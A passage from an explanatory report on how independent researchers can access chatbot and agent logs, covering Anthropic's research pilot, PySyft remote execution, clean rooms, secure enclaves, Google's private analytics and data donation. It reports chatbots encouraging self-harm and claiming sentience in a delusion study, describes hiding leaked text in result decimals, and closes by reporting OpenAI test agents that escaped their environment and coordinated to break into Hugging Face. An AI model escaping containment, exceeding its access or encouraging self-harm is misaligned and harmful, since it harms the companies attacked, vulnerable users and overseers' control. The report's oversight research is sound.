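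The audit is reasonable evidence that the published clusters are safe from a competent outsider today. The credit was a fair amount. At Lermen and colleagues' prices, $1,000 would buy at least 250 attempts to identify someone, and clusters give an attacker much less to work with than a person's own writing. But published data cannot be recalled, and the models that attackers use will improve. The result also applies only to these three studies, so a study of a rare disease, for example, would need its own audit.

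### How independent were the studies?

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Outside those grounds it had no say in the content, and the groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company. This meets Nicholas's condition that a developer should not have the final word on publication.

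These grounds are open to dispute. A company could read "confidential information" broadly, and "research accuracy" lets it comment on whether a study of its own product is right. Anthropic says it used the accuracy ground only to ask for corrections to how the groups had described its tool. It has not described any neutral person who would have settled a dispute.

Anthropic had much more control over the data than over the papers. It drew the samples, ran the queries and decided which clusters to release. It left the release decision to its Societal Impacts team, so as to favour independent research as far as possible. That was a better choice than a communications department, but the team's members are still Anthropic employees. Outsiders have to trust that the samples were random and that the company did not quietly rerun a study with unfavourable results, though there is no sign that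 it did so.

Anthropic also paid for the runs, though the funding is probably the easiest part of the arrangement to change. Applying the cost estimate from the 2024 Clio paper to 250,000 conversations and 17 facets gives about $1,900, and a more expensive model might cost four or five times as much. A university could cover that with a research grant. But it would still need the company's permission to use the logs, so researchers who hope to be invited back have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR has another reason, because it also evaluates Anthropic's models.

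Publishing the data is the best safeguard in the pilot. Anyone can now recalculate Stanford's percentages, or read the clusters and reach a different conclusion, without Anthropic's approval. This makes it possible to catch a researcher who interpreted the results too favorably to Anthropic, although outsiders still cannot check the labels.

The pilot did not really test the groups' freedom to publish, because much of what they have found so far is neutral or favorable to Anthropic. They found that people stay in charge, that friction is often useful, and that newer models save more time. This probably reflects the questions they chose rather than any pressure. A study of how often Claude gives dangerous medical advice, or of whether heavy users become dependent on it, would be a harder test.

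### Why the programme is slow to scale

The pilot took about six months to produce early results from three studies. Anthropic found the work slow by the standards of an AI company and demanding of its staff. Staff had to explain the tool to each group, help rewrite the facets, run the trials on WildChat, take the final version through legal and privacy review, read the clusters, and check the write-up. Running more studies does little to reduce this work, because each new question can fail or expose people in its own way.

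A study that used only multiple-choice questions would take less work, because it would produce counts instead of written descriptions and nobody would have to read hundreds of clusters for private details. Anthropic could also keep a library of facets that earlier groups had tested and let new researchers combine them under a lighter review. Researchers would get answers sooner, but mostly to questions that someone had already thought of.

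Researchers would save more time if they could first test their questions on more realistic conversations. Anthropic says it is exploring how outsiders could develop their questions more effectively in advance. If a few thousand Claude users agreed to let vetted researchers read their conversations, a group could see what the model had misread and correct its facets before the main run. These volunteers would not be typical of all Claude users, but they would resemble them more closely than WildChat's users do.

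So far, Anthropic has opened a form where researchers can say what they would like to study. It has not said how many researchers it will accept or who will choose them. If it keeps choosing groups it already knows, the programme could grow considerably without including any critics.

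## Can outsiders run their own analysis without taking the data away?

Outsiders can run their own code on a company's records and take away only the results. Software for this exists, and several companies have tried it. But the best-documented outside studies used data about recommended videos and job adverts, not chatbot conversations. Outsiders also generally have to trust the company to provide genuine and complete records.

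### How remote execution works

Government statisticians have long offered something similar in person. At the US government's secure data centres, approved researchers leave their electronics outside, work at a locked-down computer and hand their code to an analyst. Staff send them the results later, if the project passes review.

With remote execution, an outside researcher's code runs where the data is stored, so the data doesn't have to move. OpenMined's software for this, PySyft, lets a researcher write a program for data she can't see. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* demonstrates this on a log of 100 prompts and answers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

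1. The owner loads the log onto a server, together with a mock copy that has the same columns and number of rows but invented contents.
2. The researcher opens an account and downloads the mock copy.
3. She writes her analysis in the programming language Python and tests it on the mock copy.
4. She submits the code with a description of the project.
5. The owner reads the code, tries it on the mock copy and may ask for changes.
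6. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real log.
7. The researcher downloads the result, which in the demonstration measured how toxic GPT-2's answers were.

A PySyft user therefore has more freedom than the researchers in Anthropic's pilot, who had to rely on the company's own tool. But she still can't read the conversations, and invented data lacks the messiness of real data. If the mock log contains no misspelled drug names, for example, her program may miss everyone who misspells "sertraline".

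### A request to approve, and three to send back

Suppose a university pharmacist wants to know how often a chatbot's replies about antidepressants advise the user to see a doctor. Her code finds the conversations that name an antidepressant and uses a small language model to label whether each reply gives that advice. The developer should decide whether to allow the analysis based on what the code returns.

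| What the code returns | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly share of replies that recommend a doctor, as a whole percentage, for months with at least 1,000 users | March: 62% | Approve it |
| The same share for every user number | User 83112: 0% | Refuse, because each row is about one person |
| Number of users who mention an antidepressant, a veterinary job and the city marathon | 1 | Refuse, because a colleague of the veterinary nurse could learn her secret |
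| The monthly share to six decimal places | 62.030120% | Ask for rounding |

A dishonest researcher could use the last request, which looks harmless, to hide text in the decimals of the result. If 01 stands for A and 02 for B, the digits 03, 01 and 20 spell "cat", and a longer number could spell out a user's message. Rounding the result prevents this without harming the study.

A reviewer would probably notice code that returns one row per user, but could miss a disguised leak in a 500-line program. She would also need to compare each request with earlier ones, in case someone could subtract one result from another to work out one user's data. Software that automatically rounds every answer and adds noise would prevent some of the leaks she misses.

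### The trials at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of OpenMined's software. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early support of PySyft, so their account is not entirely independent.

One trial came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil-society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. The US and New Zealand governments launched it with Twitter and Microsoft, according to the OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*.

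In 2023, outside researchers used PySyft to study Dailymotion, a French video platform. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the platform's algorithm recommended it. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They also examined how LinkedIn distributed job adverts across industries. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reported that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations.

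The records came from real use of recommendation algorithms, and a row about a video contains a title and some numbers. A mistake in reviewing the code would matter much more with chatbot logs, where a row may contain a stranger's medical history. Beers and Toner do not report how long the trial took or whether anything failed. They mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined's summary includes no findings from it.

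OpenMined also claims that the method freed the researchers from legal liability because they never saw the underlying data. That claim is too broad for chat logs, since running a researcher's program on EU users' conversations still uses personal data, and somebody needs a lawful basis for that.

### The data clean room in OpenAI's study

A data clean room lets two organisations combine records that neither will hand to the other. OpenAI used one in 2025 to compare how people in different occupations used ChatGPT, for *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (the later study of users in four countries has the same title). OpenAI had the conversations, and an outside vendor obtained job and education data from public sources for about 130,000 users.

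OpenAI's software removed personal details from these users' messages, and a language model labelled the messages, for example as work-related or not. In the clean room, the team could relate the labels to each group's industry, occupation, seniority, company size and highest degree. Nobody on the team read the messages or saw an individual's job record.

Before a query could run on the vendor's data, a committee of six co-authors had to agree to it, and then the vendor had to approve the code. The vendor accepted only code that returned groups of at least 100 users. If the data contained 99 anaesthetists, for example, the result would leave them out or count them under a broader heading such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted the job data when the study ended.

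Only tables left the room, and they showed, among other things, that educated users and people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. The team warned that the 130,000 users might not represent everyone, because job data existed for only some people. It excluded users who had opted out of model training, but those who remained had not necessarily agreed to let OpenAI link their chats to their jobs.

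Six of the seven authors had an affiliation with OpenAI, so the clean room did little to open the company's logs to independent researchers. It mainly kept the vendor and OpenAI from seeing each other's records. University researchers could write their own queries under the same arrangement, but only if OpenAI invited them. Outsiders can check some of the labelling, because the team published its labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages.

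### How a secure enclave proves what it runs

In an ordinary remote-execution system, the pharmacist can't tell whether the developer ran her program or a slightly different one. A secure enclave gives her evidence of which program ran, through a procedure called remote attestation.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. Nobody can read the key, but the manufacturer's certificates let anyone recognise a signature that depends on it.
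2. The developer loads the pharmacist's program into the enclave. The chip calculates a measurement, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one character of the program.
3. The chip signs the measurement, and the developer sends it to the pharmacist.
4. She calculates the measurement of her own copy and checks that the two match and that the signature is valid.
5. The developer sends the log to the enclave through an encrypted connection. The chip encrypts its memory, so whoever operates the machine sees only scrambled data.
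6. The program runs, the result leaves and the enclave shuts down.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that an enclave does not by itself restrict what software sends over the network. A program that posted every conversation online would pass the check if it matched the version everyone had approved, so somebody still has to read the code.

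An enclave also can't hide a log from a developer that already has a copy. For ordinary chatbot logs, its main benefits are that the outsider can check the program and that a cloud company hosting the machine can't read the data.

Cryptography can protect data during a calculation without a special chip, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes this as computationally demanding for language models and describes enclaves as efficient. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for enclaves on NVIDIA's AI chips.

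Trask and colleagues describe the other trial in Beers and Toner's paper. It took place in 2024 and tested a model instead of studying usage logs. The UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) wanted to question a model without showing Anthropic the questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the institute from seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The trial was a rehearsal using public substitutes, GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

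Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The test worked, but participants found the security details overwhelming and wanted something as simple as a browser's padlock icon. The institute's researcher could also see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide.

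In August 2026, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reported a trial in which both sides had confidential material to protect. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined, the testers never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts or answers. The trial again involved no users' conversations, but it suggests that a large developer's lawyers and security staff can accept this kind of system.

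### Google's statistics from the Recorder app

Google has used enclaves to analyse real records of AI use. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company studies Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises speech. Google wanted to know, for example, whether people were recording business meetings or notes to themselves.

1. If a user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it.
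2. A key service in an enclave gives the decryption key only to enclaves running a listed program. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains the policy and the key service's software, so Google can't secretly give one user weaker protection than another.
3. Inside an enclave, a small version of Google's open model Gemma sorts each transcript into a topic.
4. The system counts the topics, adds enough noise to satisfy differential privacy, and releases the counts. Epsilon was 1 in Google's published example.

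Suppose a Google employee tells the model to look for transcripts about one woman's divorce. The true count might be 1 or 0, but random noise with a typical size of 1.4 would make the two hard to tell apart. The noise has an advantage over code review because it protects her even if nobody spots the bad question.

The way software chooses its settings can also leak information. Google's system limits how many topics one upload can count towards, and sets the limit near the 83rd percentile of topics per upload. Suppose an attacker mixes Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, of which 82 have one topic and 17 have two. If the uploads are sorted from fewest topics to most, the 83rd has one topic if Alice's has one, and two if hers has two. An exact percentile would therefore reveal her number of topics, so Google adds noise to the percentile calculation as well.

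The guarantee has gaps. Lagzdin and Ramage call it "user-level", but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) says the system protects each upload separately. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once during the period covered. The system also doesn't yet prevent side-channel leaks, in which someone infers private information from clues such as the length of an encrypted file or how long a program takes to run. Outsiders cannot verify that Google deletes the uploads on time.

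Anyone can inspect the published code, but Google chooses the questions. The access policy does not record the question, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever Google asks. An outsider could therefore confirm that a statistic was private but not what it measured. A version of the system for independent research would need to publish the exact question and the model used to answer it.

OpenAI uses Private Safety Processing on business customers' logs, but only for its own safety monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer keeps the text on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it under an encryption key that the customer controls.

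OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout of Private Safety Processing in September. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Researchers can't use it, but a similar system could in principle run an approved academic analysis on logs that OpenAI never holds in readable form, though each customer would have to agree.

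### Counting across several companies

When several companies hold logs, a researcher can send the same program to each and combine only the results. This is called federated statistics, because each organisation keeps its own records. Beers and Toner mention that OpenMined is supporting the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy in such joint analyses.

A company may want to keep its total hidden even from the researcher. Suppose three chatbot companies find 120, 300 and 80 conversations in which somebody asks about a recalled medicine. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

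| Company | True count | Secret numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | + 417 + 95 | 632 |
| B | 300 | − 417 + 230 | 113 |
| C | 80 | − 230 − 95 | −245 |
| Total | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The secret numbers cancel in the total, so the researcher learns that there were 500 conversations but not which company had the most. But if A and B compared their true counts, they could subtract them from the total to get C's count. Adding noise would make their answer less exact.

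This kind of addition takes little computation, so each company could use a language model to label its own logs and use the cryptography only to add up the final numbers. The companies would need to use the same model and instructions, or they might count different things. The total would also count a person three times if they asked all three chatbots.

OpenMined proposes letting several owners put their data in one enclave, where each can veto any use of its own data. This could help researchers learn what happened to people after they used a chatbot, which they can't learn from chat logs alone. For instance, a hospital and an AI developer could compare advice about chest pain with later admissions without exchanging files. They would still need a lawful way to match patients with accounts, which is likely to be harder than running the analysis.

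### Is the log complete?

An enclave can prove that the pharmacist's program ran correctly even if the developer had already deleted the worst replies from the log. OpenMined acknowledges that in PySyft's simplest arrangement, an auditor has to trust that the data is genuine. It has proposed more advanced arrangements to make tampering harder, and Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs as future work. The newspapers' dispute with OpenAI over its 20 million conversations shows why it matters whether logs are complete.

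Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany want users to be able to see every piece of their data that leaves an enclave. In their system, software must record what it will send, to whom and why, and wait for confirmation before sending it. A ledger in another enclave stores these records so that nobody can alter or remove one unnoticed.

A dishonest company could still keep two ledgers and show users the one with fewer records. To prevent this, each ledger creates its own signing key. The user checks which key the AI service is using before she sends any data, and later checks that the records were signed with the same key. In a test on tasks that often used outside services, recording everything increased the time the tasks took by 0.44%.

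A developer could adapt this idea for research by having its chatbot record a fingerprint of each conversation before replying. If a user later deleted a conversation, its fingerprint would remain, so a researcher could tell that a conversation was missing without seeing its text. But the developer would have to build this into the service, and it could not prove anything about logs recorded before then.

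Researchers could make a rougher check today by holding, say, 50 ordinary-looking conversations with a chatbot and later running code that looks for them in the log. If the developer had deleted a random 10% of all conversations, the chance that all 50 would remain is about 0.5%. The check would not catch a developer that removed only conversations about self-harm, unless some of the 50 were about self-harm.

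### How the methods compare

| Method | Who can read the raw text? | Who can check the code? | Can the output still leak? | Can an outsider tell whether the data is complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic remote execution | The developer | The researcher and developer, but only the developer knows what ran | Yes, if the reviewer misses something | No |
| Data clean room | Each party can read its own data, subject to its own rules | Both parties before it runs | Yes, through combinations of large groups | No |
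| Secure enclave | The developer, if it keeps a copy, but not the machine's host | Everyone with the code, through attestation | Yes, if the approved code allows it | Not without a separate record |
| Google's system | The user, but not Google's staff | Anyone | Only within the limit set by epsilon, apart from side channels | No |
| Federated statistics | Each company can read its own logs | The researcher and companies | Yes, especially with few companies | No |

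For chat logs, the strongest arrangement would probably combine these methods. An outsider would write the analysis, an enclave would run it, and software would add noise to the results before they leave the enclave. Someone would still need to check separately that the developer had supplied the whole log.

### Cost, faulty hardware and the owner's veto

Reviewing code may cost more than running it. If a developer received 200 requests a year and each took three hours to review, the reviews would take about a third of one employee's time. A large company could afford that, and could save time by approving common types of query in advance. Enclaves add other work, because updating the software inside an enclave changes its measurement and outsiders have to check it again. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems.

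Enclaves also have flaws, and Lagzdin and Ramage qualify their claims by citing "known weaknesses" in current hardware. In October 2025, academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD servers. The secrets included keys used for attestation, which could let an attacker fake the proof that an enclave is genuine. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has when it runs the enclave in its own building. Using a neutral host would reduce the danger, and removing identifying details beforehand would limit the harm if the enclave failed.

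The hardest objection to resolve with technology is that the data's owner can refuse requests. Beers and Toner acknowledge that in every deployment of OpenMined's software up to that point, the owner could reject any question. A developer might approve a study of recipes and reject one of suicidal users, and the public would see only the recipe study. Publishing a list of refused requests, with the reasons, would take little effort and make this pattern visible.

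Beers and Toner want legislation to make companies allow important studies that they would rather decline. They point to a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation would vet researchers and social media companies would have to give them data. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes the decision about whether to give researchers access away from the largest platforms. A regulator could specify remote execution as the method of access.

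They also conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing. That conclusion is fair for requests that return only rounded totals for large groups, but premature for more detailed work on chat logs, because their evidence came from recommendation data and a test with five rows of biology questions.

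## Can users give their own logs to researchers?

Users can give researchers copies of their own conversations, a practice called data donation. This usually requires little help from the developer, who can veto remote execution but cannot easily stop customers from sharing their own chats. Researchers also get the raw text, so they can check their labels against it. The main drawback is that donors are volunteers, so their conversations may differ a good deal from other people's.

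### Four ways to donate

A research team can offer a free chatbot to anyone who agrees to share what they write. The developer only has to sell the team API access to a model. But the team pays for every reply, and users may write differently because they know from the start that strangers will read their messages.

Alternatively, a user can download her chat history and upload it to the researchers, if the developer provides an export tool or answers individual requests for data. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of chatbots' environmental impact, lists the steps for ChatGPT: open the settings, choose "Export Data", click an emailed link, unzip a folder and find the right file. Some people will give up before finishing. The file also contains the user's whole chat history, so a veterinary nurse who wants to donate her questions about rotas must first remove any she wants to keep private, such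 as one about antidepressants.

A browser extension can copy conversations from the chatbot's web page without the developer's help. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes an extension that works with most chatbots and lets users delete conversations before any leave their computer. But a redesign of the chatbot's website can break an extension, and collecting chats from phone apps is much harder.

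The easiest method for users would be a "share with researchers" button, or an API that sends logs to a research team with the user's permission. The developer would have to build either one and decide what data it included. Nicholas warns that a developer could release prompts without the replies, or only a user's last five conversations.

In August 2024 he found that no major AI company had such an API. ChatGPT let users download their chats, while Gemini, Claude, Bing Copilot and Grok did not, though those four may have added downloads since. In February 2026, 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria used ChatGPT's export to donate 202,590 conversations, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026). None of the donation studies described here used a donation feature built by a developer.

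The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to a copy of their personal data, even when a company offers no export tool. A formal request takes more effort than using one, and the company normally has a month to answer it.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

The two best-known public collections came from free chatbots. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering two chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Users didn't need an account. Before they could chat, new users had to accept an agreement covering the collection, use and publication of their conversations, then confirm again that the conversations could be published.

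Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of conversations from a site where visitors could try 25 models and compare their answers. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. People often accept such terms without reading them, so WildChat's second message is better evidence of consent.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
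| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25, with about half the conversations on Vicuna-13B |
| Personal details | Software masked names, phone numbers and similar details | The team tried to remove conversations that contained them |
| Harmful content | Kept | Kept |

Zhao and colleagues also replaced each IP address in WildChat with a scrambled code and published the user's country and state. The code lets researchers link conversations that probably came from one person, which carries the same risk as the random number that linked the nurse's chats. They wrote that tracing a conversation to an individual was "not feasible", which was too confident, since researchers later found a passport number in the published text.

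Both teams were open about who their users were. WildChat attracted people who wanted anonymity and probably many who work in computing. LMSYS-Chat-1M's users were mostly hobbyists and researchers testing new models. Only 7,304 of its conversations were with GPT-4, and some groups of nearly identical prompts appeared to come from automated scripts. Both datasets are also out of date, since they record how people used AI in 2023 and early 2024.

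### Newer public collections

WildChat-4.8M extends the original to July 2025 and contains about 4.7 million conversations, but it is less useful than its size suggests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in daily traffic in the later months and filtered out 677,000 conversations that came from only 3,099 addresses. The dataset is also poor for studying how people change. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that nearly 95% of WildChat-4.8M's users had a single conversation, and only 837 of 2.6 million had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

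*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared through public links. The researchers found the links through the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, then copied the conversations and masked personal details. They did not need to run a chatbot or recruit anyone. The collection runs to October 2025 and keeps features that WildChat lacks, such as the sources an answer cited.

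These users did not know that researchers would read their chats, so they had no reason to perform for them. But they chose which conversations to publish, and people are more likely to share a funny or impressive answer than a dull one. This also hardly counts as donation, because someone who makes a conversation public by posting a link for friends has not agreed to have it kept in a permanent dataset.

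### The Stanford study of delusions

Donated logs can document harms that are too rare or too personal to appear in a developer's published statistics. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot had become conscious.

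From September 2025 to January 2026, the team, led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, advertised a survey in which people could upload their logs. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group, which removed identifying details first. Journalists who had investigated particular cases also referred people.

The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read in full, so a language model checked each one against 28 descriptions of behaviour. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages.

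When users sent suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, because 16.7% is how often they discouraged violence.

Because the team had the raw text, two members could read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot could not find such errors.

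The study cannot show how common such delusions are or whether chatbots cause them. The 19 people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The team also had no comparison group or medical records. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which is now old. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share cases of harm, including borderline ones, with independent researchers. Unlike researchers who rely on volunteers, a developer could count such cases across all its users.

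### A study of 300 ordinary histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* followed people's habits over a much longer period. Its 300 donors, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, had used ChatGPT for an average of 714 days. They received $5 for their conversations and $2 for a survey. Almost half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply, so ChatGPT's export tool probably mattered more to them than the legal right.

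Health was the most common subject, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggested next steps rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A single snapshot of a developer's logs would not have shown this change in the same people's behaviour. Part of the rise could reflect longer conversations, which give users more suggestions to take up.

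The study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This requirement makes sense for research on changing habits, but it excludes occasional users, so the study's figures describe committed ones.

### How volunteers distort the results

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 heavy users, who each have 30 conversations a month, and 9,000 light users, who each have 10. A researcher wants to know what share of conversations is for companionship. One in ten heavy users donates their logs, compared with one in 100 light users.

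| | All conversations | For companionship | Donated conversations | For companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Light users | 90,000 | 900 | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 120,000 | 6,900 (5.8%) | 3,900 | 609 (15.6%) |

Companionship makes up about 6% of use but almost 16% of the donated conversations. Recruiting ten times as many donors in the same way would not correct this imbalance, because the proportions would stay the same.

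The researcher could correct the figure by counting each heavy user's conversation ten times and each light user's 100 times, which gives 6,900 out of 120,000 again. But she would need to know how many heavy and light users the chatbot has, and the developer may not publish that. The correction also assumes that heavy users who donate are like heavy users who refuse. If lonely people are more willing to donate, the corrected figure will still be too high.

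Real donors do not always follow this pattern. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and compared the 237 who donated their chats with those who did not. People who used the service more intensely were less likely to donate, as were people with higher well-being. Single people, long-standing users and those who confided more in the chatbot were more likely to donate. A researcher therefore cannot assume that donated chats exaggerate heavy use. The team could measure the bias because non-donors had also answered the survey, and it adjusted its results with a statistical model of who donates.

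Refusals are common even among people who take part in paid research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 established ChatGPT users (about 27%) completed an earlier study and donated their histories. The researchers invited those 767 to a follow-up, and 425 took part, about 15% of the original group. The researchers could not fully know why people dropped out at each stage.

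### How far public collections differ from ordinary use

A direct test of how closely a public collection resembles a developer's logs would compare the two for the same service and period, using the same labels. Outsiders cannot run that test, but there are signs of large differences. For example, some questions in Anthropic's pilot worked on WildChat but gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

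The public collections also differ in what users ask for. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, users asked for help with writing in 62% and for factual information in 6%. In ShareChat, users sought information in 34% of their messages to ChatGPT. OpenAI studied its own logs and found that the three main uses were practical guidance, seeking information and writing. WildChat therefore probably underrepresents factual questions, although the three projects defined their categories differently.

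The share of harmful content also varies between datasets. The same OpenAI filter flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat but 2.9% in ShareChat, presumably because people are less willing to publish sexual conversations than to have them on an anonymous site. Neither figure is a good estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. Some topics also appear in only one dataset. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing these datasets, found a distinct group of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

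*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studied ShareChat and WildChat-4.8M together, cautions that differences between the two datasets may come from how each team collected its data, the users' locations or the model versions. The same caution applies to using two collections from different years to show that behaviour has changed.

### Other people's secrets, and too much data

Donated chats can expose people who never consented. If the nurse donates a chat in which she pasted a colleague's message about a miscarriage, someone at the same practice may recognize the colleague even if her name is removed. Donors can also hand over an employer's confidential documents without noticing, especially when they donate several years of chats.

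Researchers can reduce these risks by collecting less data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* did not collect the file with users' names and contact details, and it made uploaded documents optional, although it paid an extra $3 for them. The Character.AI study let donors review and redact their chats on their own computers. Redaction protects people best if donors remember what is in the file, and few will reread thousands of messages for a few dollars.

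Researchers can answer simple questions without receiving the conversations. *GPTFootprint* asked participants to run a short program that counted their ChatGPT queries, and to report only the totals. Participants were promised in the instructions that nobody else would have access to their history, but the program ran in Google Colab, which normally processes files on Google's servers. A version that ran entirely on the participant's computer would have been safer.

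Other studies ask for more than chat logs. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 donors in India gave their Google searches and YouTube histories as well as their ChatGPT logs. Researchers could use the combined data to learn things that chats alone don't show, such as whether people check a chatbot's medical advice elsewhere. Combining the data would also make the donors far easier to identify.

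Donors may not be able to withdraw their data later. According to the consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the team could not delete a history on request after donation because it kept no link between the donor and the data. This protects donors if the data leaks, but a donor who later remembers an embarrassing conversation cannot have it deleted. A team could instead give each donor a random deletion code and keep no record of who received it.

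### Blocked extensions and fake researchers

Extensions depend on the developer tolerating them. Nicholas describes automated copying from websites as a legal grey area, even when the user has agreed to it. Companies can block it with technical measures. Their terms also differ on who owns a chatbot's answers. When he checked in 2024, OpenAI's business terms gave customers ownership, while Cohere kept the rights to its models' outputs.

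A company can also close the researchers' accounts. Facebook did this in 2021 to a team at New York University whose browser extension, Ad Observer, collected political adverts from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and supported it. A university may abandon a project because it cannot afford a lawsuit, even one it would probably win. Nicholas therefore wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect logs with users' consent.

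Any such protection would have to exclude people who only pose as researchers. A fraudster could copy a university's logo, offer $10 for a chat history and search the uploads for passwords or material for blackmail. Donors can check whether an ethics committee has approved the study, and they can contact the university through its own website, but many will not bother.

Checking researchers' credentials would not be enough, as Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal showed. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's API also gave his app data on their friends, up to 87 million people in all, and he passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Kogan was a real academic, so the failure was in the limits on what the app could collect and where the data could go.

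A developer that built a donation button could enforce such limits and check who receives the logs. Regulators could vet the researchers instead, as they do under the Digital Services Act, so that the developer couldn't exclude its critics. Users would still decide whether to donate.

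## What access do investigators get to the logs of AI agents?

Developers have let outside investigators read raw logs of AI agents, but have not publicly offered researchers the same access to ordinary users' chats. The logs came from the developers' own agents, which were running tests or doing internal work, so they contained little private information about users. The developers also kept considerable control over what the investigators saw and published.

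### How agent logs differ from chats

The imaginary agent that sent invoice reminders made about a dozen tool calls, but an agent on a hard programming task can make thousands. An investigator may have to read the hundred calls before one to understand it, and some calls return whole web pages or files.

Many agent logs include reasoning text, which the model writes as it works through a problem before acting. This text is often the best evidence of why an agent did something, although it may not give the real reasons. If agents exchange messages, the explanation for one agent's action may be in another agent's log.

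An AI agent's log contains any passwords, access keys and other companies' data that the agent used or found. If an agent breaks into a supplier's database, its log will contain a copy of what it read there, and the supplier may object to anyone sharing that data.

When a developer's own staff start the agents, customer privacy and contracts don't prevent the developer from sharing the logs, but security and trade secrets matter more. A transcript of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions for repeating it, and a large collection of a leading model's reasoning could help a rival train its own model.

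### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

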